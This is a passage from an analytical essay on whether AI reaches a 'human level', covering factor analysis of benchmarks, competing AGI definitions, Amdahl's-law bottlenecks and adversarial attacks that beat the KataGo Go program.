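Other researchers have found the same pattern with factor analysis and related methods, which psychologists use to look for general intelligence in people. Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated language models as the test-takers and found that one component accounted for 90% of the variation across 19 models and five benchmarks.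 *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. An earlier analysis by Ilić and Gignac, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found 65.6%.

Such correlations weaken the argument from arbitrary weights. The ranking in the table above reversed because system A was ahead on two tests and behind on the other two. If one system is better than another at nearly everything, almost any sensible weights will rank them the same way. Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly allow for this, since they say a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that correlations between abilities are weak, and among language models those correlations are strong.

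Some of this strength comes from how companies develop models. Each new model is supposed to improve on the last at everything, so old models are bad at most things and new ones are good at most things. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the main component's share fell from 90% to 77%, which is still higher than the usual figure for people. He also warns that a shared factor is a statistical summary and need not be a single capacity that causes the scores. The scores could rise together because models learn from similar text and companies train them with the same benchmarks in mind.

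The factor may also be getting weaker. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those from September 2024 onward, when models trained to reason at length arrived. The later group contained only four models, too few to establish a change. Ho and colleagues also say that one number cannot fully describe a model. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images. These exceptions are small compared with the overall pattern, and the single-factor reply holds up well as a claim about how language models compare with each other.

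### Whether people fit on the models' line

A scale that ranks AI systems has a human level only if people can be placed on it too. Among cars, engine power, acceleration and top speed largely rise together, so one number would rank cars fairly well. But that number would not show where to put a horse, which is slower than a car on a road but can cross a ditch.

A simple version of the factor model shows where the problem arises. Model $i$'s score on benchmark $j$ is

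$$x_{ij} = \mu_j + \lambda_j g_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the models' average score on that benchmark, $g_i$ is model $i$'s general factor, $\lambda_j$ is the effect of that factor on the score, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever is left over. Any weakness that all models share lowers $\mu_j$ and has no effect on the correlations between them. Suppose that models average 50 on both a visual puzzle test and a science test, and that each unit of $g$ adds ten points to both. A person who scores 90 on the puzzles and 30 on the science has a $g$ of 4 by the first test and −2 by the second. This can happen even if the two tests correlate perfectly among models.

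Psychologists call the missing condition measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. *Position* (2025) argues that comparisons between people and language models are not valid without it. A weaker form requires only $\lambda_j$ to be the same for both groups, so $\mu_j$ may differ. As the example shows, this is not enough to place a person on the models' scale.

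Epoch AI, the research group behind much of Ho and colleagues' work, turned the method into a regularly updated index. As presented in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index had no human baseline and no value that counted as AGI. In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to add people to the original scale in *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, by collecting published human scores and entering groups of people as though they were models. With all 38 benchmarks included, average people ranked as more capable than experts in their own fields.

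This is because the scale rates tests as harder when models do worse on them. Average people do well on common-sense and visual tests that models used to fail, which raised their scores a great deal. After the lab removed eight such benchmarks, the groups fell into a sensible order, with average people at 0.55, skilled people outside their own field at 1.54, experts at 2.54 and top performers at 4.53. Experts were level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But this is a human level for technical and scientific questions only, and the lab obtained it by leaving out tests on which people and models differ most.

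The first result is weaker evidence against a common line than it looks, because most groups had only two to four scores and there were no scores for average people on the hardest tests. The lab suspects that missing data caused much of the anomaly. Some of the human baselines also came from very few people. A perfect score on one test of visual physics came from three volunteers, and a 40% score on difficult mathematics problems came from one doctoral student in computer science.

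The lab's second attempt, *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), rated models and people on four abilities. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on PhD-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, and the lab notes that "one index cannot produce both of these orderings." The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a one-axis version did.

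At the end of August 2026, the best models outperformed every group of people on scientific knowledge, although the lab thinks this reflects breadth of recall more than skill at doing science. On long tasks that require an agent, they were about level with skilled non-specialists. On abstract puzzles, they were probably above average people and below experts. The fourth axis uses older question-answering tests that nobody had run on the newest models, so it shows little about them.

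These positions are uncertain. The lab had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and had to make assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as non-specialists at everything. Four of its ten runs placed people differently, though in those runs the best models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles. The case against a single line is stronger than the case for these exact positions, because it rests on a reversal visible in the raw scores.

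With several axes, AI reaches the human level over a period of time, not on a single date. A system above every group of people on all the axes would have a higher predicted score on every benchmark, so no choice of weights could rank it below them. Before then, whether it ranks above them depends on the weights. The lab estimates that models have been ahead on the science axis since 2023, and its central forecast is that they will pass the best people on abstract puzzles by mid-2028. That would make the period about five years long, but the forecast assumes that recent trends continue in a straight line, and its 95% intervals extend as late as 2035.

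## The view that a human-level threshold can be defined

Even if intelligence has no natural human level, people can agree on a threshold, as they do with legal adulthood. People don't usually change much on their eighteenth birthday, but the rule works because the date is clear. A threshold for human-level AI is harder to define because someone has to choose whose performance counts, on which tasks and at what cost.

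Four definitions from 2023 to 2026 differ most over systems that are far above people at one thing and below them at another. An imaginary system of this kind knows more than the experts in every field and outperforms 60% of skilled people at reasoning, reading, vision and the other main mental abilities. But it remembers nothing once a session ends, and a session has room for only about a day's work.

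### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores rise and fall together. Most major IQ tests now follow this theory. Each ability is worth up to 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

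| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

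Many of the tests are easy for people. To test memory storage, an examiner might ask for the grocery list from an earlier conversation or the plot of a film shown to the model last weekend. One sample question for memory retrieval is which strategy Napoleon used to win his South African campaign. Napoleon never fought there, so the question tests whether a model invents facts. Neither model earned any points for avoiding this.

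Each ability's score is capped at 10%, so a system gets no extra credit for outperforming a well-educated adult. A hypothetical system with full marks for nine abilities and none for memory storage scores 90%. If its enormous knowledge could earn 20% instead of 10%, it would reach 100% and count as an AGI despite having no lasting memory.

Even with the ceiling, nine good scores can outweigh a zero. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a system with a 90% total but a zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia that severely limited it. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores with the total. They also warn about "capability contortions", in which developers use a strength to work around a weakness and so hide it.

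The weights inside each ability are also open to dispute. Planning is worth 1% of the total, the same as working out which letter is missing from a word. Someone who wanted to know whether an agent could run a project would surely give planning more weight. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable, and they weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth. A score of 100% means mastering everything on the list, which they distinguish from having a college degree, and many graduates would presumably score lower.

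Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging the scores at all, because a severe weakness in memory or reasoning can limit everything else a system does. He combines the $n$ scores $s_i$ with a generalised mean, in which a number $p$ controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

At $p=1$ this is the ordinary average. Low scores count for more as $p$ falls, and as $p$ approaches minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score. A system that scored 90% on every ability would get 90% at any $p$. GPT-5 gets 58% at $p=1$, a point more than in the original paper, but 16% at $p=0$ (the geometric mean) and 0% at $p=-1$. Fourati prefers to average the results for all values of $p$ between −1 and 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

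These figures are less reliable than they look because they depend on how Fourati handles zero scores. A single zero makes the overall result zero whenever $p$ is zero or less, so he replaces each zero with one millionth. If he had used 1%, GPT-5's score at $p=0$ would have been about 39% rather than 16%. The strict versions of the measure therefore depend on the difference between a model with no memory and one with almost none, which the tests are far too coarse to detect.

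GPT-5's 57% is also old, but in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, estimated a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He expected ordinary engineering to supply most of the missing points, but thought memory storage would need a breakthrough about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models of 2024. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

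### A floor with strengths above it

Morris and colleagues set a system's level of AGI by its weakest ability, so its other abilities can exceed that level. Their jaggedness index measures how uneven a system's abilities are.

The levels come from an earlier Google DeepMind framework, Levels of AGI. As Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?*, a "competent" AGI does as well as the median skilled person, an "expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile, and a superintelligent one outperforms everyone. The comparison is with skilled people because employers don't fill most jobs at random. The tasks cover a wide range of mental work, including planning and judging one's own performance. A 2025 update put the systems of the time at "emerging", the level below competent.

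The imaginary system can't be competent, because its memory is far below the median. Making its other nine abilities superhuman wouldn't change its level, but raising its memory to the median would make it competent. An average would instead count improvements in every ability equally, until that ability reached the ceiling.

Morris and colleagues think the importance of a system's strengths depends partly on its floor. They expect a system with an "emerging" floor to have little effect on society even if it is brilliant at mathematics, because most uses also require some memory or planning. With a "competent" floor, the right strengths might bring changes that people had expected only from an expert AGI. They also think that very uneven systems could transform society long before the floor across all skills reaches AGI. Policymakers therefore learn fairly little from the floor unless they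 also know which abilities are above it, and by how much.

The floor also depends on how many abilities are on the list, because adding one can lower it but never raise it. Morris and colleagues discuss lists of ten to twenty mental abilities, a US government database with 232 work activities, and a European one with about 14,000 skills. A system that failed at one of those 14,000 skills would have the same floor as a system that failed at all of them.

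People would do badly by this standard too. If ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be at or above the median in all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share would be higher, but nobody matches the median surgeon at surgery, the median lawyer at law and the median translator at translation. Morris and colleagues recognise that each person's abilities are uneven, so they use groups of people as their baseline. An AGI rated "competent" on a long list of professional skills would therefore be more capable across that list than any one person has been.

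### Experts with a time limit

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo sorts tasks by length instead of by ability. In his terms, a $t$-AGI outperforms the majority of human experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has time $t$ per task.

A 1-second AGI has to be better at recognising objects and answering trivia questions than people who have one second per task. A 1-minute AGI has to answer questions about a short text or video. The tasks for a 1-hour AGI include taking exams, diagnosing patients and giving legal opinions, and those for a 1-day AGI include reviewing a scientific paper or developing a new app. A 1-month AGI has to supervise large projects and become proficient in new fields. Ngo thought a 1-year AGI would have to beat people at basically everything, since longer projects can almost always be divided into parts. In 2023, he judged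 existing systems to be 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from 1-hour AGIs.

If being better than 60% of skilled people at each ability is enough to beat most experts, the imaginary system is a 1-day AGI, because a task that fits into one session requires no lasting memory. But it isn't a 1-month AGI, because by the second week of a project it would have forgotten the first. A weakness counts against a system only once the tasks are long enough to expose it. Rating the system by task length is more useful to an employer than either 90% or "below competent", because it shows roughly how much work the system can do before someone has to step in.

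The word "most" also makes the standard easier to meet. A system could fail at 40% of all day-long tasks, such as every task that involves looking at something, and still be a 1-day AGI.

Ngo expected the first $100t$-AGI to be much better than any person at tasks that take only time $t$. A working day is about a hundred times as long as five minutes, so the first 1-day AGI should be far better than anyone at five-minute tasks. Ngo's argument is similar to Grace's, but it compares task lengths instead of skills.

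Ngo added a second number to describe superhuman systems. A $(t,n)$-AGI beats any group of $n$ people who work together on a task for time $t$. He typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which could outdo all of humanity in a year-long project. One system can have very different values of $n$ for tasks of different lengths. It might beat teams of a hundred people at most one-minute tasks and lose to a single expert at month-long ones. The two numbers then describe a curve rather than one threshold, and the curve shows the task lengths at which the system is superhuman and those at which it falls short.

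One reader objected that an expert's second of thought draws on decades of learning. The physicist Edward Witten could instantly answer questions about string theory that the AI systems of 2023 could not answer in any amount of time. The reader suggested comparing AI with a person who has read the whole internet but has no specialised experience. Ngo replied that choosing questions one expert had already studied would be unfair, and that his framework already counts a month of new research as a month-long task.

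The same reader argued that tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty. Summarising a 10,000-page book might take a person a month, but he expected AI to manage it fairly soon. He had once spent a month or two working out the design of an unusual laser sensor, building up new concepts as he went, and he thought language models would never do that without new algorithms. Ngo agreed that month-long tasks wouldn't all become possible at once, but expected them to arrive closer together than people would otherwise think. If the reader is right about how far apart they will arrive, a single value of $t$ hides much of the unevenness that the definition was meant to handle.

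### Judging AI as we judge people

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in Nature, that it does. They start from the informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They don't try to turn this into an exact test, writing that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary" (quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous). But they think we can still recognise clear cases. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator does not, even though it is superhuman at arithmetic.

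Supporters of this view argue that critics ask more of machines than of people. No individual knows everything or can solve every problem, so a machine doesn't have to. People have false memories and biases, so making up facts doesn't disqualify a model from being human-level. We judge whether other people understand something by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.

They concluded that the best language models had already met the first two of their three tiers of evidence, adequate conversation and expert performance. On conversation, Johnson cites a March 2025 experiment at their university in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. The expert tier includes competent creative and practical reasoning as well as olympiad medals and PhD-level problems. General intelligence doesn't require the third tier, revolutionary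 scientific discovery. Results such as the 2026 disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture make it harder to argue that this tier is far out of reach.

The imaginary system would almost certainly qualify as human-level, because it can converse and do a day of expert work in many fields. Its knowledge alone would not be enough, since a calculator also has a superhuman ability but is not human-level. Its amnesia probably doesn't disqualify it. David Duffy, a commenter on the Daily Nous post, compared language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that impairs memory, and did not think such deficits meant a lack of general intelligence.

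This is a fair point about intelligence, but the comparison with individuals excuses gaps in knowledge much better than it excuses missing abilities that almost all people have. Nobody knows all of law and medicine, so it would be odd to require that of a machine. But nearly everyone can learn from last week's mistakes. A lawyer who knows no medicine could study it for several years, which a system without lasting memory couldn't do. The argument also gives no exact threshold, so it leaves open how many common human abilities a system may lack.

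Several philosophers found the commentary's use of terms too loose. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, criticises it for switching from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were the same. In the Daily Nous discussion, Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then call it an anthropocentric bias to expect a machine to control a body. Chen and colleagues cite Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, as evidence that intelligence doesn't require movement. That supports leaving movement out of the definition, but someone still has to choose which human tasks count.

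In the same discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised an older objection, that a large enough look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible message, could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He concluded that how a machine works is relevant evidence, just as it is relevant that an exam candidate had a phone. This is a serious difficulty for any definition of thinking based on behaviour. It matters much less for predicting when machines will replace workers or speed up research, because a table that did the same work would have the same effects.

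### Whether test scores show generality

Nature also published a reply by the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, the behavioural researcher Valerio Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models. The longer version on Marcus's blog, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that Chen and colleagues mistake high scores for general intelligence. The term AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and a fixed set of tests can't establish that. Companies also have strong reasons to train their models on the tests or on very similar material.

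Their best evidence concerns how models reach their answers. In a 2025 experiment by Loru and colleagues, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident ratings. This difference could cause serious harm in a hospital or a newsroom, and a benchmark that marks only the final answer would miss it.

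The economic evidence is weaker. It includes an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise total productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and studies in which AI could reliably do only a small part of most jobs. Acemoglu's estimate is a forecast, and the job studies date from 2023. Even very capable models would also raise productivity little if companies adopted them slowly.

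Quattrociocchi and colleagues also dismiss the proofs that language models have found for some of Erdős's problems. They say the proofs mainly show an ability to search quickly through existing techniques and combine them, and that some of the problems remained open only because few people had tried them. This criticism was fair for many of the easier problems, but it doesn't apply to the unit-distance conjecture, which many geometers had worked on.

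If they are right about benchmarks, the problem extends beyond Chen and colleagues' tiers. A floor, a $t$-AGI and the score out of 100 also require someone to choose tests, although Marcus co-authored that last definition and the reply cites it with approval. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by specifying tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so an examiner can rephrase a question or write a new one. Two examiners may then give the same model different totals. A definition that companies can't train for is therefore likely to be harder to apply consistently.

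### Where the verdicts differ

The four definitions lead to four different verdicts on the imaginary system. Changing the system in two ways shows which abilities the verdicts depend on. The second column shows the verdicts if its memory were better than 60% of people's. The third shows them if it still had no lasting memory and its knowledge were reduced to the level of its other abilities.

| Definition | Original system | With a good memory | With ordinary knowledge |
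|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 90% | 100%, an AGI | 90% |
| Morris and colleagues | Below competent | Competent | Below competent |
| Ngo | 1-day AGI | Probably at least a 1-month AGI | 1-day AGI |
| Chen and colleagues | Generally intelligent | Generally intelligent | Generally intelligent |

Repairing the memory changes three of the four verdicts, but removing the superhuman knowledge changes none. A company or a government would still notice that knowledge was missing. A threshold of this kind can therefore be clear without affecting Grace's claim, because it marks when a system meets the last requirement but doesn't measure how far the system exceeds the others. Of the four, only Ngo's group version has a number that keeps rising above the human level.

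None of the definitions sets a limit on cost either. Ngo suggests that the right measure of cost might be the share of the world's computing power a system uses, but he expects that a system able to do a task at all will nearly always need only a negligible share. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost every task, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people. If the imaginary system cost ten billion dollars a year to run, every verdict on it in the table would stay the same, but it would put very few people out of work.

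People disagree in similar ways about real systems. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on the model as the moment AGI was created. The research firm Forrester called it an early form of competent AGI, based on how it learns, collaborates and builds tools, but acknowledged that it learned only within a session and still needed close supervision. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the AGI Society thought the published evidence did not yet show that it was an AGI. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada de la AGI* reports that Marcus estimated it might meet one or two of ten criteria he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

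Some of the disagreement was about how to distinguish the model from the software around it. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models and 62.7% with the standard setup. The standard setup let the model choose what notes to keep. The adapted software also preserved the model's internal reasoning between requests and compressed long histories, as Diario TI explains. The organisation behind the test said that even a near-perfect score did not prove AGI, because the environments are closed and have fixed goals.

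Morris and colleagues distinguish between measuring a model and measuring a system that includes its tools. To simplify their method, they compare the model alone with people who also have no tools. For the imaginary system, this choice could matter more than the choice of definition. It would have no lasting memory if only the model counted, but if it could keep good notes between sessions and the notes counted as part of it, it might pass many of the memory tests, reach a higher floor and finish month-long projects.

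## The view that the weakest necessary ability sets the limit

A system that knows more than any expert may still be unable to do a job if it lacks one ability the job requires. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick gives the example of Cochrane reviews, which combine the evidence from studies on a medical question. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve reviews in two days, a task that would have taken people about twelve work-years. The model screened more than 146,000 citations, extracted the data, ran the statistics and was more accurate than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers to ask for unpublished data, as reviewers routinely do. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but Mollick concludes that an expert still has to handle such cases.

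Neither missing skill is difficult. An agent with an email account could probably send those requests today, so the gap may have come mostly from how the researchers set up the model. Other weaknesses Mollick listed in December 2025 were harder to fix. Models read medical images too poorly to replace doctors, were too agreeable to replace therapists, and still made up facts too often for work that requires complete accuracy.

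If a system lacks an ability that a job requires, the job stays unfinished unless a person can supply that ability, however strong the system's other abilities are. When a person does supply it, their share of the work limits how much the system can speed up the job.

### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out this limit in 1967 for computers with many processors, but it applies to any process in which only some of the work gets faster. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster. The rest still takes $1-p$, and the accelerated part now takes $p/s$. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

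$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-p)+\frac{p}{s}}$$

If AI makes 90% of the work 100 times faster, the job takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of its original time, so it goes about 9.2 times faster. If AI does the same for only 50% of the work, the job goes about twice as fast.

| Share of the work accelerated | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
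| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

An AI that can do 99% of the work at ten times human speed is as useful here as one that can do 90% at a hundred times human speed. Once a system is fast, extending what it can do usually helps more than making it faster.

The Cochrane reviews illustrate how much a small amount of remaining human work can limit a speedup. Twelve work-years are about 3,000 working days, so finishing in two days is a 1,500-fold speedup. Suppose, for illustration, that a person still had to do 1% of the original work, or 30 days. The job would then take 32 days and go about 94 times faster. A model ten times as fast would save less than two of those days.

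Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same steps in the same proportions, but they may change how they work. Ten experts could share the 30 days of human work and finish it in three, or the team could decide that the unpublished data aren't worth the wait. Even a ninefold speedup would be enormous by ordinary standards. The law therefore gives good reason to expect much less than a hundredfold gain from a system that is a hundred times faster at most things, but it doesn't show that the gain will be small.

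### Slow steps outside the AI system

Some delays have nothing to do with the AI's abilities. Mollick points out that AI can find promising drugs much faster than older methods, but researchers still have to recruit patients for clinical trials, give them the drug and monitor them. The US regulator also requires people to review each application. These steps would take just as long even if the AI matched people at every mental ability. If it produced ten times as many good candidates, the rate of approval would limit how many reached patients.

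Arvind Narayanan, the critic of Moravec's paradox, and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor make this point the basis of a general account in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that better AI affects society only after someone has turned it into products, people have learned to use them, and organisations and laws have adapted. Each stage has its own speed limit. In slides with the same title, Narayanan illustrates the early stages with programming, where the language model is the invention, a code editor that uses it is the product, and individuals who make simple apps with it are the early adopters.

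Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy. But in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says this will take decades rather than months or years. A follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), explains that they expect slow effects even if AI itself keeps improving rapidly. Their example of slow institutional change is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology although the failure to modernise is very costly.

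This argument is broader than Mollick's, because the slowest step need not be an ability. It also makes parity less important. If hospitals take ten years to reorganise around a new tool, it matters little whether the tool matched doctors at everything in the first year or the third.

Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), disagree about which users matter most. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, accepts that the most cautious industries will determine how long AI takes to replace every job. She is more concerned about where the first explosive effects might appear. She argues that people who use AI to cause harm won't wait for regulators, and that AI companies might use their systems almost entirely for further AI research, so the rest of the world would see little change until late in the process. Narayanan replies that the effects outside the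 companies will be gradual whatever happens inside them.

Cotra's objection seems right about risk, because a slow step in one industry doesn't hold back an industry without that step. AI research doesn't have to recruit patients, though it has slow steps of its own, such as waiting for experiments to run. Narayanan (2026) also allows for an exception in *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he defends the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself. He still thinks no milestone in a company's lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

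### Reverse salients

When one weakness holds back a whole system, engineers have a strong reason to work on it. The historian Thomas Hughes noticed this in the development of electrical systems, where progress often stalled on a single technical or social problem, which he called a reverse salient. Mollick expects AI companies to concentrate on reverse salients too, so he thinks progress will come in lurches.

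His main example is slide decks. For over a year, language models had been able to summarise a book and plan a presentation, but they had to write code to draw each slide, and the results were dull. In late 2025, Google released an image generator called Nano Banana Pro that was good enough to produce each slide as a single picture. The images still had flaws and users couldn't edit them, but the models' older skills at summarising and planning suddenly became much more useful. In an interview with Sana Labs, Mollick gives two earlier examples of weak spots, counting the letters in a word and olympiad mathematics. Both improved suddenly when companies introduced models trained to reason at length.

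Amdahl's law shows why such a change can be so abrupt. When AI does 90% of a job a hundred times faster, the whole job goes 9.2 times faster. If AI then learns to do the other 10% a hundred times faster as well, the whole job goes 100 times faster. That is about an elevenfold gain from one improvement, because the slow 10% no longer limits the benefit of the AI's existing speed on the rest. If the bottleneck argument is right, superhuman abilities should have limited effects for a while and then, in some jobs, very large ones with little warning.

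How long this takes depends on the weakness. Mollick thinks lasting memory may be harder to add than researchers expect, in which case AI might become extremely capable and still never do everything people do. He also notes that every sudden advance so far has left other work that needs a person. Narayanan similarly argues that jobs are bundles of tasks, and that as AI takes over some of them, employers redefine the job around the rest.

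### Search in place of judgement

The bottleneck argument assumes that we know which abilities a task requires. We usually infer this from how people do the task, but a machine may do it differently. The first chess programs to beat grandmasters probably judged positions less well than their opponents did, but won because they could examine far more sequences of moves. A program could use search in place of much of the judgement that a human champion needs.

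The board game Go provides a more precise test, because researchers have identified skills that strong programs lacked. One is reading a ladder, a common pattern in which one player chases the other's stones across the board. Beginners learn it early. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that the program ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders. Yet ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Anyone who had treated ladder reading as a necessary ability would have badly underestimated the program.

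KataGo, a later program, had a more serious weakness. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and combines this with a search through possible continuations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat KataGo by playing only against fixed copies of it. The second program learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then to surround and capture the ring. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game and often did not detect its mistake until one move before the capture.

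The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it lost to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, learned its strategy from records of its games. He then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of their games without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would be enough for a professional to beat practically any opponent.

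More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most of its games against the attacker. It lost 97% with 4,096 steps of search per move, 82% with a million, and 72% with ten million, though the last two figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million steps take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Search probably helps so little because KataGo uses the same network to judge all the positions it reaches. If the network misjudges the ring in all of them, examining more positions mostly repeats the error until the search reaches the capture.

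Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring to its training. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker, but after further training the attacker won 92% of games with a slight variation.
- The researchers put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which it learned to resist an attacker and the attacker then learned to beat it again. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender used a moderate amount of search.
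- They built a professional-level program with a different type of neural network. Attackers beat it with the same kind of ring.

People find the variations equally easy to defend against once they understand the idea. The programs apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning what the rings had in common. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, which is how such programs learn. A program that practises only against itself rarely meets an opponent that exploits the mistakes it can't detect.

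The Go results support the idea that, in ordinary play, superhuman strengths can make up for a missing skill. KataGo had been public since 2019 and professionals used it to analyse their games, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Its strengths stopped being enough once an opponent searched for positions in which the missing skill was essential. A bank that uses AI to detect fraud will face such opponents, but a company that uses it to translate manuals may never face one.

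### Working around a missing memory

The "capability contortions" that Hendrycks and colleagues warn about are substitutions of the same kind in language models. Both of their examples involve memory. The first uses a large context window, which lets a model take a lot of text into account at once. A model that can't remember a company's software from last week can read all of it again today. The second uses retrieval, in which the model looks up relevant documents before it answers. Retrieval makes up for unreliable recall of what the model learned in training, and it can also hide that the model has no memory of its own experience.

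Hendrycks and colleagues object that long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and don't work for tasks that require weeks of accumulated knowledge. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens of notes each day and rereads all its earlier notes every morning. Over a project of 20 working days, it rereads 19 million tokens. Over 240 days, it rereads almost 2.9 billion, or about 150 times as much for a project 12 times as long. Rereading summaries instead would take less computation, but the agent would have to predict which details it would need.

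They compare an artificial mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, however good the others are. This comparison may be too pessimistic for tasks where a workaround fully makes up for the weakness. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with the help of software that preserved its earlier reasoning. People also rely on notebooks and search engines, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that human intelligence is special because of our mastery of tools rather than our biology. An employer mainly needs to know whether a workaround will still work when the project gets longer.

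### When substitution works

The most important proposed substitution is in research. Good researchers have taste, a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. An AI without taste might instead try every plausible idea and keep the ones that work.

Suppose a problem has 20 plausible approaches, only one of which works, and a person needs a month to try each. A researcher with good taste finds the right one on the third attempt, after three months. An AI that works 100 times faster can try all 20 in six days, so it doesn't need taste. But suppose each attempt includes a half-month experiment that AI can't speed up, and the laboratory can run only one experiment at a time. Trying all 20 approaches now takes the AI about ten months, while the researcher still needs at most three. With 20 sets of equipment, the AI would finish in about half a month. Speed can replace taste only if attempts use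 few resources and don't have to queue for a slow step.

The AI also has to recognise the approach that works. In mathematics, a proof-checking program can do this almost perfectly. If a test instead wrongly accepts one bad approach in 20, and only one of 20 approaches is good, it will accept about one bad approach along with the good one. If only one of 1,000 is good, it will accept about 50 bad ones, and finding the good one among them takes the judgement that the search was supposed to replace.

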